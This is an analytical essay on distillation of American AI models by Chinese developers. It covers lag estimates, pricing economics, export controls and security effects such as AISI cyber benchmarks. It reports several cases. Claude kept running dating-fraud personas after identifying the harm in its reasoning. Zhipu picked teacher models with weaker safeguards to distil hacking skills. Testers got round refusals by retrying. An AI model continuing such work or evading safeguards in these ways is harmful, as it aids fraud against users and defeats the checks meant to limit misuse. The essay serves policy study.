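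If distillation mattered a lot, Chinese models trained after the change should fall further behind, especially in the skills that the companies had distilled most heavily, such as agentic coding and long reasoning. Alibaba, which Anthropic says ran the largest campaign, should also lose more ground than companies that used American models less. If distillation mattered little, Chinese models should stay about as far behind the frontier as before in all of these areas.

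ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, the Hindustan Times reports. He acknowledged that this was causing ByteDance to fall behind, but thought companies that relied on distillation would struggle to overtake the leading developers. His admission is some of the best evidence that distillation helps, since he had good information and no obvious reason to exaggerate his own company's weakness. If other Chinese companies now slow to ByteDance's pace, defences against distillation are a likely cause.

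Any effect will take time to appear. Companies still have the text they collected before the autumn, and Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a training run takes, so models released before early 2027 will show little of it. A company's lag can't grow by more than one month per month, even if its models stop improving. If losing its teacher slowed a company to half the frontier's pace, its lag would take ten months to grow from five months to ten.

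Because each extra example usually adds less than the one before, a company that loses 90% of its data may keep much more than 10% of the benefit, especially if it saves its remaining requests for the hardest problems. If exchanges fell in the same proportion as reasoning tokens, a 90% cut from the September total would leave 19 million exchanges, more than the 16 million that Anthropic reported in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.9 million.

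Other changes could also widen the gap. The United States announced on 16 November that it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, which could slow Chinese developers just as the loss of data begins to affect them. Epoch AI quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying that the gap may already have been widening months before the new defences. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare the lag across skills and companies, not just the average.

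A steady lag would be hard to interpret too. It could mean that Chinese companies never needed American outputs much, or that they found another supply. Uren expected in July that the grey market would adapt to anything short of a complete ban, because its paying customers also include students, programmers and hobbyists, whose saved conversations can be sold as training data. Anthropic says its measures may not remain effective. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how much text Chinese companies are still collecting from all American providers.

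By late November 2026, there appeared to be no published results for Chinese models trained wholly after the new defences took effect.

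## Economic effects before parity

A weaker model can take business from a stronger one long before it catches up, because customers buy models for particular jobs. Suppose a company uses a frontier model to sort invoices and draft contracts. It will move the invoices to a cheaper model once that model sorts them well enough, but it may keep using the frontier model for contracts for years.

### Switching one task at a time

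Using a slightly weaker model can save a lot of money. According to *Why Anthropic Freaked Out the AI Industry This Week* (2026), Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5. Xiaomi's open-weight model MiMo v2.5 Pro cost $0.43 and $0.87, and wasn't far behind Anthropic's models on Arena, a public leaderboard.

Suppose a job requires a model to read 50,000 tokens and write 10,000. At those prices, it costs $1.00 with Fable 5 and about 3 cents with MiMo. The buyer also has to put failures right. If each failure costs h to fix, the cheaper model is the better buy when

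$$(p_L - p_S)\,h < c_L - c_S$$

where p_L and p_S are the success rates of the expensive and cheap models, and c_L and c_S are their prices per job. With invented success rates of 95% and 85%, the cheap model wins whenever a failure costs less than $9.70. A clerk can correct a misfiled invoice for less than that, but a wrong clause in a contract could cost thousands. The same ten-point difference in ability is therefore trivial for one job and decisive for the other.

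The leader can win some jobs back by cutting its prices. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, 20% less than Fable 5.1, which cost $10 and $50 (Willison, 2026). The example job would then cost 80 cents, and using the cheap model would save money only if a failure cost less than $7.70.

A buyer can also use both models, trying the cheap one first and passing only its failures to the expensive one. The average cost is then 3 cents plus 15% of $1.00, or 18 cents. If the expensive model completes 70% of the jobs that the cheap one failed, the pair completes 95.5%, slightly more than the expensive model alone. The leader keeps the customer but loses 85% of its revenue from these jobs. This approach requires a reliable way to detect failures, so it suits code with good tests better than legal advice.

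There is little public data on how many buyers have switched. Epoch AI notes that several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, are Chinese, but warns that this is misleading because most Claude users probably don't use OpenRouter. Developers who use OpenRouter are probably also unusually willing to switch. The Information's *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost* describes customers who accept higher costs. Both can be true if buyers move routine work to cheap models and pay more for work that only the best models can do.

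None of this shows how much distillation contributed to the low prices. Anthropic has accused Xiaomi of distilling Claude, but a model can also be cheap because it is small or efficiently designed, or because its developer accepts a low margin.

### When small models are enough

Small models may be especially able to replace large ones in agents, because much of an agent's work is repetitive. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by Nvidia researchers, defines a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The paper argues that an agent's instructions already restrict a large model to a small part of its ability, such as extracting a date or writing a command in one fixed format. A small model trained for that format could do the same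 work.

The paper estimates that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 billion to 175 billion parameters. A developer can also fine-tune the small model in a few GPU hours, so fixing a fault might take a night instead of weeks. For jobs that need broader reasoning or open conversation, the paper recommends using small models by default and calling a large one only when necessary. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends the same division, reserving large models for the hardest cases, such as safety-critical judgements and the synthesis of very long documents.

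An agent's ordinary work can supply the data to train its replacement. The Nvidia researchers suggest that a company record its agent's calls to the large model, remove private information, group the calls into recurring tasks and fine-tune a small model for each task. As a rule of thumb, they consider 10,000 to 100,000 examples enough. A leader can therefore lose routine work to its own customers as well as to rival developers, although its terms may limit this. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's terms, for example, restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions.

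Critics reply that a larger model of the same generation understands language better, even on narrow tasks. The Nvidia researchers answer that a developer can fine-tune the small model for its task, and that a well-designed agent breaks a job into parts simple enough for it. This works for jobs that can be divided into simple parts. But if one part requires broad judgement, such as deciding whether a customer's complaint is a legal threat, the small model can get that part wrong and cause the whole job to fail.

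Another objection is that large providers have economies of scale. A provider with thousands of customers can keep its chips busy, while a company with its own small model pays for chips that often sit idle. If the small model costs one-twentieth as much to run but its chips are in use only 5% of the time, each job costs as much as on a large model whose chips are always busy. The company also has to pay people to maintain the system. The researchers accept this objection and say that whether a small model saves money depends on the case.

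Their evidence also includes the claim that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 student outperforms GPT-4o, but the student's large leads were in competition mathematics, which few office agents need.

### An invented leader's break-even

If cheap followers take routine work, the leader has less time to recover its development costs. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, the venture capitalist Mike Volpi asked whether it pays to be at the cutting edge if that costs eight times as much as following closely. His question appeared in a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished.

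The following model, in which every number is invented, shows how the answer depends on lag. A leader spends $2 billion developing an AI model. As long as no follower has anything comparable, the AI model earns $400 million a month after running costs. Once a follower catches up, the earnings stop. The leader's profit is then

$$\pi = mL - D$$

where m is the monthly earnings, L is the follower's lag in months and D is the development cost. The leader breaks even after five months. With a lag of seven months, it makes a profit of $0.8 billion, and with a lag of four months, it loses $0.4 billion. Distillation that shortened the lag by three months would turn a good investment into a bad one.

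The assumption that earnings stop is too harsh. Some customers will stay because they trust the leader with their data, like its support or don't want to rebuild their software. Others need abilities that the follower hasn't reproduced. If the leader keeps a share k of its monthly earnings until the model goes out of use after H months, its profit becomes

$$\pi = mL + k\,m\,(H - L) - D$$

With a useful life of 12 months and a lag of four, the leader breaks even if it keeps 12.5% of its earnings for the remaining eight months. Suppose 40% of its earnings come from tasks that the follower's model can't do, and a sixth of the rest come from customers who stay anyway. The leader then keeps half of its earnings after the lag and makes a profit of $1.2 billion with a four-month lag, compared with $1.8 billion with a seven-month lag. The shorter lag costs it $0.6 billion but no longer makes the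 investment unprofitable.

A leader can also release a new model before the follower catches up with the old one. In the harsh version of the example, a release every four months would always keep the leader ahead of a follower with a four-month lag. But each model would earn only $1.6 billion before its successor replaced it, so the strategy would be profitable only if each new model cost less than that. Successors may cost less than earlier models because they reuse data, tools and lessons, or more because each advance is harder than the last.

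Price competition has the opposite effect. If a customer pays $100 and running the model costs $40, a 20% price cut reduces the leader's earnings from that customer by a third, from $60 to $40, even if the leader keeps every customer.

Investors have similar worries about real companies. When Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude, Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, told Fortune (2026) that the dispute could make Anthropic look strategically important or make investors doubt its future profits, and he expected the doubts to matter more. But he also called Anthropic's revenue growth "incredible". This was almost a year and a half after Volpi asked his question, so cheap followers evidently hadn't stopped customers from paying Anthropic, though rapid revenue growth doesn't establish that the company recovers the cost of developing its models.

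### What a follower gains and what it depends on

Learning from a stronger model saves a follower time and some computing power. The Hindustan Times reports that American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can skip much of that work by learning from a teacher, and a training set like the one for DeepSeek's R1 students would cost it about $86,000. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse a good answer to an expensive query indefinitely.

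Competition between followers adds to the pressure to copy. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter about Chinese AI, describes new American features that reappear in Chinese products about four to six months later. A company that spends a year inventing something different could lose its customers to one that copies. A former ByteDance researcher told the newsletter that shortages of chips and good data had led some companies to distil Claude instead of building their own training infrastructure.

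Distilling another company's models saves money now but could leave a company without the skills it needs later. Zhang Yiming seems to have had this risk in mind in July when he banned ByteDance's AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation mostly reproduces what Claude can already do, so it might keep closing the gap but would make it hard to move ahead. ByteDance can afford this policy more easily than most companies because its other businesses can support it while its models are inferior.

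Zhang may have had other reasons for the ban. The Information reported that ByteDance wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, though Zhang could also have been sincerely worried about dependence. AI Under Heaven says in a note that ByteDance had already banned the distillation of closed models in 2023, so either the new rule mainly affected other companies' open-weight models or some teams had ignored the old one. If ByteDance had stopped distilling Claude in 2023, giving up Claude can't explain why it began to fall behind in 2026. Zhang's admission that the ban was setting ByteDance back is still evidence that distillation helps, but not necessarily distillation from Claude.

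Other Chinese researchers share his concern about dependence. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it moved from imitation to originality. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who trained a Qwen model on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle innovation. The Hindustan Times reports that some researchers at Chinese companies think that if AI systems begin to build their own successors, the process may need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have.

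Lambert's example of Claude Sonnet, which overtook its teacher Claude Opus, is evidence against a strict limit at the teacher's level. A student can surpass its teacher because its developer can keep only the teacher's best answers, add its own reinforcement learning or combine the strengths of several teachers. For example, a company could train its model on coding answers from one rival's model and mathematics answers from another's, and end up with a better all-round model than either.

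However, Anthropic owned both Opus and Sonnet, so it had full access to the teacher and could use all its own chips and methods to improve the student. A follower that learns through a closed API has less access, and the leader continues to improve while the follower trains. If training takes three months, the follower could surpass the model it copied after the leader has already released a better one.

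The example therefore refutes the claim that a student can never pass its teacher, but not Zhang's weaker claim that passing the leader is difficult. Epoch AI similarly thinks that, of the ways companies with few chips can use them more efficiently, only new inventions give them a chance to overtake the leaders. But a company that has closed most of the gap by imitation needs a smaller invention to get ahead. The long-term effect of distillation probably depends on how a follower uses the chips and time it saves. Its dependence may be temporary if it uses them for its own research, but if it uses them to copy the next release faster, it may never develop the ability to lead.

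### Why activity can rise more than output

A model's effect on the economy as a whole depends mainly on how much useful work gets finished. A model with narrow autonomy can do one part of a job very quickly and leave people with more work in the next part.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this for AI coding tools in general, not for distilled models. They combined public data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of AI use. The data covered more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

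The study covers three generations of tools: those that complete the line a programmer is typing, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that finish a task on their own. The table gives a developer's activity after adopting all three, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
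| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Developers still had to review the extra code, decide what to include and prepare each version for users.

The researchers describe each stage with a formula that economists call a constant-elasticity production function. A simple version with equal weights, which is an invented simplification, is

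$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Y is finished output, X is the work that AI speeds up, H is the human effort that follows it, and σ measures how easily X and H can replace each other. σ is estimated at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. X, H and Y all start at 1. If AI multiplies X by 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. But if X rose 2.8-fold and reviewers also became 30% more productive, output would rise by 59%.

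The economic effect of narrow autonomy therefore depends on which stage a student can do alone. Once reviewers have more code than they can read, a distilled model that writes even more would add little, while a less impressive model that reliably checked code could add much more.

Customers may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found that the number of new apps rose but their total use in the first three months after release did not. The share of new apps that didn't attract even a modest audience also rose. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data are consistent with both explanations.

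Developers in the study chose whether to adopt the tools, so those who did may have differed from their matches in ways the researchers couldn't see. The two groups showed no sign of different trends before adoption, which makes this less likely. The researchers could judge software quality only indirectly, and the data mostly leaves out programs that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit may be. The results may not apply to other kinds of work, and they conflict with a randomised trial cited in the paper, in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% slower.

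### Gains for users and the cost of defences

The leader's lost earnings are partly a gain for its customers. A buyer who moves a $1.00 job to a model that charges 3 cents saves 97 cents, and a buyer who stays with the leader may still benefit from lower prices.

Small developers also gain. Mint reports that NovaSky, a research lab at the University of California, Berkeley, spent $450 distilling an open model from Alibaba. NovaSky said the result matched a recent OpenAI model. That was probably true only on the tests the lab chose, but many small companies need a model for only a few tasks. A startup soon used the lab's work to help build another model. Businesses that run a small model on their own computers can also keep their data private. China's government wants similar benefits for its factories, and in January 2026 eight of its agencies published guidance that supports distillation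 for industrial use. The guidance does not tell companies to distil American models.

Defences against distillation put some of these gains at risk. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude* argues that nobody can tell a distiller's question from an ordinary one, so a company can only stop distillation completely by limiting who may use its model, which conflicts with selling it as widely as possible. The argument is weaker for whole campaigns than for single questions, because a company can often recognise a campaign from patterns across thousands of accounts.

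The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might give up about 5–7% of its revenue because of its new defences, but doesn't explain the figure. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company has acknowledged turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. Anthropic's profits may fall by less than its revenue, because it no longer has to run its chips for those requests. If it is short of chips, it can sell that capacity to other customers.

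If such defences cost the invented leader 5–7% of its earnings and the follower's lag is four months, they pay for themselves if they lengthen the lag by about six to nine days. In the version where the leader keeps half of its earnings after the follower catches up, the lag has to grow by about four to five weeks, because the defences reduce earnings for the whole year while each extra month of lag protects only half a month's earnings.

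Both results assume that the follower has no other model to imitate. If it can switch to another company's model, the defender loses revenue to a competitor and the lag barely changes. Each leader would prefer the others to pay for defences, so the leaders have a reason to act together.

Measures against imitation also burden legitimate customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that some developers had to update their software for the new restrictions. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for certain requests that it blocks before Claude answers. Anthropic puts the false alarm rate below 0.1%, but a developer who sends a million legitimate requests a month could still have several hundred wrongly blocked.

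### The value of chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly to limit the AI that Chinese companies can build. Distillation weakens this policy because it can partly replace chips. AI Under Heaven reports that Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation and treat it as seriously as chip-control violations. In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions if their covert campaigns amounted to intellectual property theft.

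Chip controls can still hold back a follower that uses distillation. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's chips, and a threefold saving from distillation lets it perform as if it had 30%. If tighter controls halve its chip supply, that falls to 15%. Ending distillation instead would reduce it to 10%, and doing both would reduce it to 5%. In this simple example, halving the follower's chip supply halves its effective supply with or without distillation.

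The saving from distillation may not stay constant. A company with fewer chips has more reason to rely on a teacher model, as the former ByteDance researcher observed, so tighter controls could encourage distillation, which undermines them. Companies also need chips to serve a distilled model to users. Distillation can reduce that need by making the model smaller, but a company with millions of customers will still need many, as will one that wants to do its own reinforcement learning.

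Cutting off Chinese developers from both chips and model outputs could also hurt the United States. The Hindustan Times compares these developers to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, who can keep up with the boat but never overtake it. If that is right, the United States could slow down for safety without losing its lead, and it might regret forcing its rivals to become independent. The argument assumes that developers who learn from American models cannot overtake them. A Chinese company with a nearly equal model and a strong research programme of its own could keep improving its model while American companies slowed down.

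## Security effects before parity

A student model can enable harm long before it matches its teacher, because an attacker only needs it to do the parts of an attack they can't do themselves. For example, a thief who writes convincing emails but can't program needs help only with the malicious software.

### When a model is good enough to do harm

Suppose an attack consists of n independent steps. The attacker completes step i alone with probability u_i, and a model completes it with probability m_i. An attacker who uses whichever is better at each step succeeds with probability

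$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \max(u_i, m_i)$$

For example, an attacker might succeed at each of the first two steps of a three-step attack 90% of the time, but at the third only 2% of the time. The whole attack then works 1.6% of the time. A student model that succeeds at the third step half the time raises this to about 40%, and a teacher that succeeds at it 90% of the time raises it to 73%. A model that made the first two steps certain but couldn't help with the third would raise it only to 2%.

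The benefit also depends on the user, and a partly transferred skill is most dangerous when the user can already do almost everything else. A novice who succeeds at each step 10% of the time has a 0.1% chance of completing all three. A model that does only the third step, again succeeding half the time, raises that chance to 0.5%.

A weaker model adds to the danger only if the attacker can't get the same help from a stronger one. Companies restrict what their strongest models will do, so people sometimes turn to models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic describes a covert platform that gave life scientists, some with links to military institutions, access to American models. Its developer used more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists intended harm, but an attacker could use the same workaround.

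### The time defenders have

Once a frontier model reaches a dangerous threshold, defenders have until widely available models reach it too. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Its length is

$$W = t_{\text{wide}}(\theta) - t_{\text{frontier}}(\theta)$$

where θ is the threshold and the two terms are the dates on which widely available and frontier models reach it. If defenders take two months to notice the new ability and five months to protect themselves, a six-month window leaves them exposed for one month. If distillation shortens the window to three months, they are exposed for four.

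Toner counts the buffer from when people can clearly forecast the ability, which may be before any model has it. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the buffer, and so does delaying the open release of powerful models. During the buffer, governments and companies could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, build defensive software with the best models, or help operators of power grids and other infrastructure improve their security. Toner offers these as illustrations and says she isn't an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) also recommends reducing the harm that a given ability does once it has spread.

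Toner doubts that governments can restrict a fixed level of ability forever, because the cost of reaching it keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each developer reach a higher level for the same money.

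In their model, a large company is the first to reach some dangerous "Capability X", followed by smaller companies and eventually individuals. By then the large company has stronger AI, which it may be able to use for defence, for example to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

Distillation weakens this reassurance. Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic model that every developer benefits equally from cheaper training, but a follower that learns from a leader's outputs reaches the leader's existing level more cheaply without improving the leader's next model. Suppose the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls threefold each year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach that level about 25 months after the leader. If distillation cut the developer's cost by another factor of three, the delay would be about 13 months.

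A stronger model may also be of little use for defence. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model of proteins might not find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a slightly weaker one. Toner adds that rapid progress could produce several threats at once, and that a new technique could suddenly make already-public models much better at hacking. A window of a few months also won't help a hospital or water company that takes years to replace vulnerable equipment.

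### How far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks

The best measurements of this window concern attacks on computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an estimate in July 2026. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

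AISI used 70 short tasks that test particular skills, and several simulated networks that test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One network, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on about 20 computers and would take a human expert around 20 hours. The table also includes a newer estimate from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

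| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Released 4 months earlier |
| AISI's short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Released 5 months earlier |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Released just under 7 months earlier |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None: it did worse than a model released 7 months earlier |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The frontier 6–7 months earlier |

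AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The lag was longer for whole simulated attacks than for single skills, as one would expect if narrow autonomy is harder to acquire than success on separate tasks. But AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has only a few. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep following a long plan.

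AISI warns against using these results to draw conclusions about other abilities. A country that plans for a six-month window in cyber defence therefore has no reason to assume the same window in biology.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. A long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Claude run, but the extra runs would help only if DeepSeek sometimes got past the step where it usually stalls.

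A later test shows how much the length of the window depends on the definition of success. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with AISI. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, three months after AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. But the best closed models completed it in six or seven of ten attempts, so Kimi K3 was far less reliable.

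If failed attempts have no consequences, a one-in-ten success rate gives an attacker about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. But on a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately left a route in. The shorter lag may be relevant for an attacker who can try thousands of poorly defended companies, while an attacker with a single well-defended target may have to wait longer.

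Kimi K3 was much further behind at turning known software flaws into working attacks. On a test of 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and about 76% for the leading American models. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, whereas the American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also reports that Kimi K3 was more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set of problems.

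Another test found a smaller gap. *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, citing WIRED) describes two simulated company networks built by the testing company Vals. A DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives, compared with about 81% for an OpenAI model that only approved users can access. In the harder network, DeepSeek achieved 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model 27. Scores like these count partial progress through an attack, so two models can score similarly even if only one can complete it.

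AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both closed models broke into a better-protected simulated network, which had no deliberately planted route in, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If an equally capable open-weight model followed 4 to 7 months later, it would arrive between January and April 2027. Almost three months of that lag had passed when AISI published its results on 1 December.

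That forecast may be too early. AISI says its estimated lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jumps that closed models have made since April. The result is also limited evidence about real networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no human defenders responded to the attacks and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, which an attacker using OpenAI's public service would have to get around.

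### Zhipu's attempt to copy cyber skills

At least one developer seems to have tried to shorten the lag by distilling cyber skills directly. Anthropic says that before Zhipu released GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking exercises and collected solutions from another American company's best model. It says they used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade those solutions.

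Zhipu had first tried to use Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards made the results worse. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose the other two models expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. This suggests that safeguards on a teacher model can prevent the transfer of a particular skill, but only if the follower can't find another good teacher with weaker safeguards.

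GLM-5.3 then became the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. This is consistent with successful distillation but doesn't prove it. Hacking exercises usually have an answer that a computer can check, so Zhipu could also have used them for reinforcement learning without a teacher model. The two lag estimates don't show whether distillation worked either, because AISI tested GLM-5.2 and Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 by different methods.

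### Fraud as a job for narrow autonomy

A dating fraud that Anthropic uncovered shows that some crimes require a model to be good at only a few things. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Once users ran out of free messages, they had to buy virtual coins to keep writing.

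Claude ran the studio's personas without help and took each conversation through a fixed series of stages. The studio hired people, about one for every three personas, to do what Claude couldn't, such as live video calls. When these workers wrote messages, they picked from three short replies suggested by a small model from another company.

The main model was Claude itself, so this case is not evidence that distillation transferred anything. It does show that narrow autonomy is enough for work like the studio's. The conversations were similar, and a bad reply would lose only one victim, so the studio could tolerate a high error rate. A distilled model that was bad at both mathematics and programming might do this job well, but the case didn't test that. The small model's part was less demanding because a person chose every reply.

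Claude's own safeguards did little to stop the fraud. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all of those Anthropic sampled, sometimes even after it had identified the harm in its reasoning. Anthropic disrupted the operation by banning the accounts, which wouldn't have worked if the studio had run an open-weight model on its own computers.

Another of Anthropic's cases shows this limit. A consultant used Claude to help build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the finished system kept working because it ran on local models.

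### Whether safeguards survive distillation

Anthropic says the safeguards that keep bad actors from misusing Claude do not transfer when another company distils it. This is necessarily true of controls outside the model, such as identity checks, account bans and the classifiers that scan requests.

Refusals are different because they appear in the text. The 2023 imitators of ChatGPT copied its way of declining offensive requests, so a student can learn to refuse if its training data includes refusals. However, a developer that keeps only correct solutions will discard refusals along with wrong answers, and one that asks only about mathematics and code may never receive any. What the student refuses will then depend mainly on its own developer's safety training.

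Tests of Chinese open-weight models found weak safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's cyber tasks, but AISI got around the refusals by trying again. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop attacks. Neither result shows that distillation caused the weakness. The testers had no version of either model trained without a teacher model's text to compare, and the developers may have put little work into safety.

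AISI also points out that anyone with a model's weights can often undo its refusal training, so it may not matter much whether refusals survive distillation into an open-weight student. It matters more when the student's developer keeps the weights private and sells access, because users can't retrain the model and the developer can add classifiers.

### Whether dangerous abilities spill over

Anthropic says its own research shows that a model distilled from a frontier model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber operations, even when the exchanges collected for training contain little about those subjects. It argues that reasoning ability improves performance on nearly every task, so a student model that learns to reason better will also get better at tasks it wasn't trained for.

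Anthropic's report doesn't describe the experiments or give any scores, so readers can't tell how large the effect was. A January 2026 paper on fine-tuning with safeguarded outputs supports the related claim that training on a restricted model's seemingly harmless answers can make an open-weight model more capable in a dangerous subject.

Other research suggests spillover will vary by subject. Tang and Yang's student models learned a general procedure from a teacher model and applied it to new problems, but they learned few of the teacher's facts. Tu and colleagues' student models did slightly worse outside the subject they had trained on. Spillover is therefore most likely when a dangerous task relies on a general skill and on facts the student model already has. Finding software flaws is close to this because it relies heavily on reading and testing code. A task that depends on obscure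 facts should benefit much less.

Kimi K3 was strong on general tests but weak at developing attacks, which may be evidence that general ability does not easily carry over to attack development. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training the model on Claude Fable's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain the uneven results. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help developing attacks, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain few examples of such work.

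If that explanation is right, general reasoning and coding data did not make up for the missing examples. But Moonshot might have had little interest in hacking skills, and nobody outside the company knows what it trained on. Kimi K3 also did better than GLM-5.2, so the general data may have improved its hacking skills somewhat without closing the gap to the American models.

A controlled experiment could settle whether distillation improves a student on a dangerous subject that the training data leaves out. Researchers would remove everything about that subject from a teacher's answers, train a student on the rest and compare it with a control, a copy of the student trained on its own answers. Suppose that, on the dangerous subject, the student scored 10% before training, the control 12%, the distilled student 14% and the teacher 70%. The teacher's answers would have added 2 points, about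 3% of the 60-point gap between the untrained student and the teacher. Anthropic's claim that distillation "can help" would be true, but the effect would matter only if the student was already very close to the dangerous threshold.

### Obstacles outside the model

An attacker with a capable model may still fail for other reasons. In a randomised trial of models from mid-2025, 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages represent four people and five.

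The trial is good evidence that those models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence that they had no effect, because so few people in either group finished. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a drop in the completion rate of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6, which would nearly double it. The trial also doesn't show how much newer models would help, or how much the same models would help a trained scientist who was missing a single step.

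Laboratory work also requires equipment, materials and manual skill, which a text-only model can't supply. Weaker models may not help much with the planning either. Anthropic describes a researcher working on a dangerous virus who used two of its weaker models because Anthropic's safeguards would have blocked the work on stronger ones. It estimated that the models mostly provided clerical help with data analysis and study design. Attacks on computers face fewer physical obstacles, which is another reason not to apply the cyber lag to biology.

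Some of the risk in biology may not depend on general-purpose models. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3. Specialised models like this could become dangerous without distillation from a frontier chatbot, so limiting distillation wouldn't prevent that risk.

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used open-weight models in July 2026 to help fight off a hacking attempt by OpenAI's agents. Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals, told WIRED that low prices also help companies test and protect their own systems.

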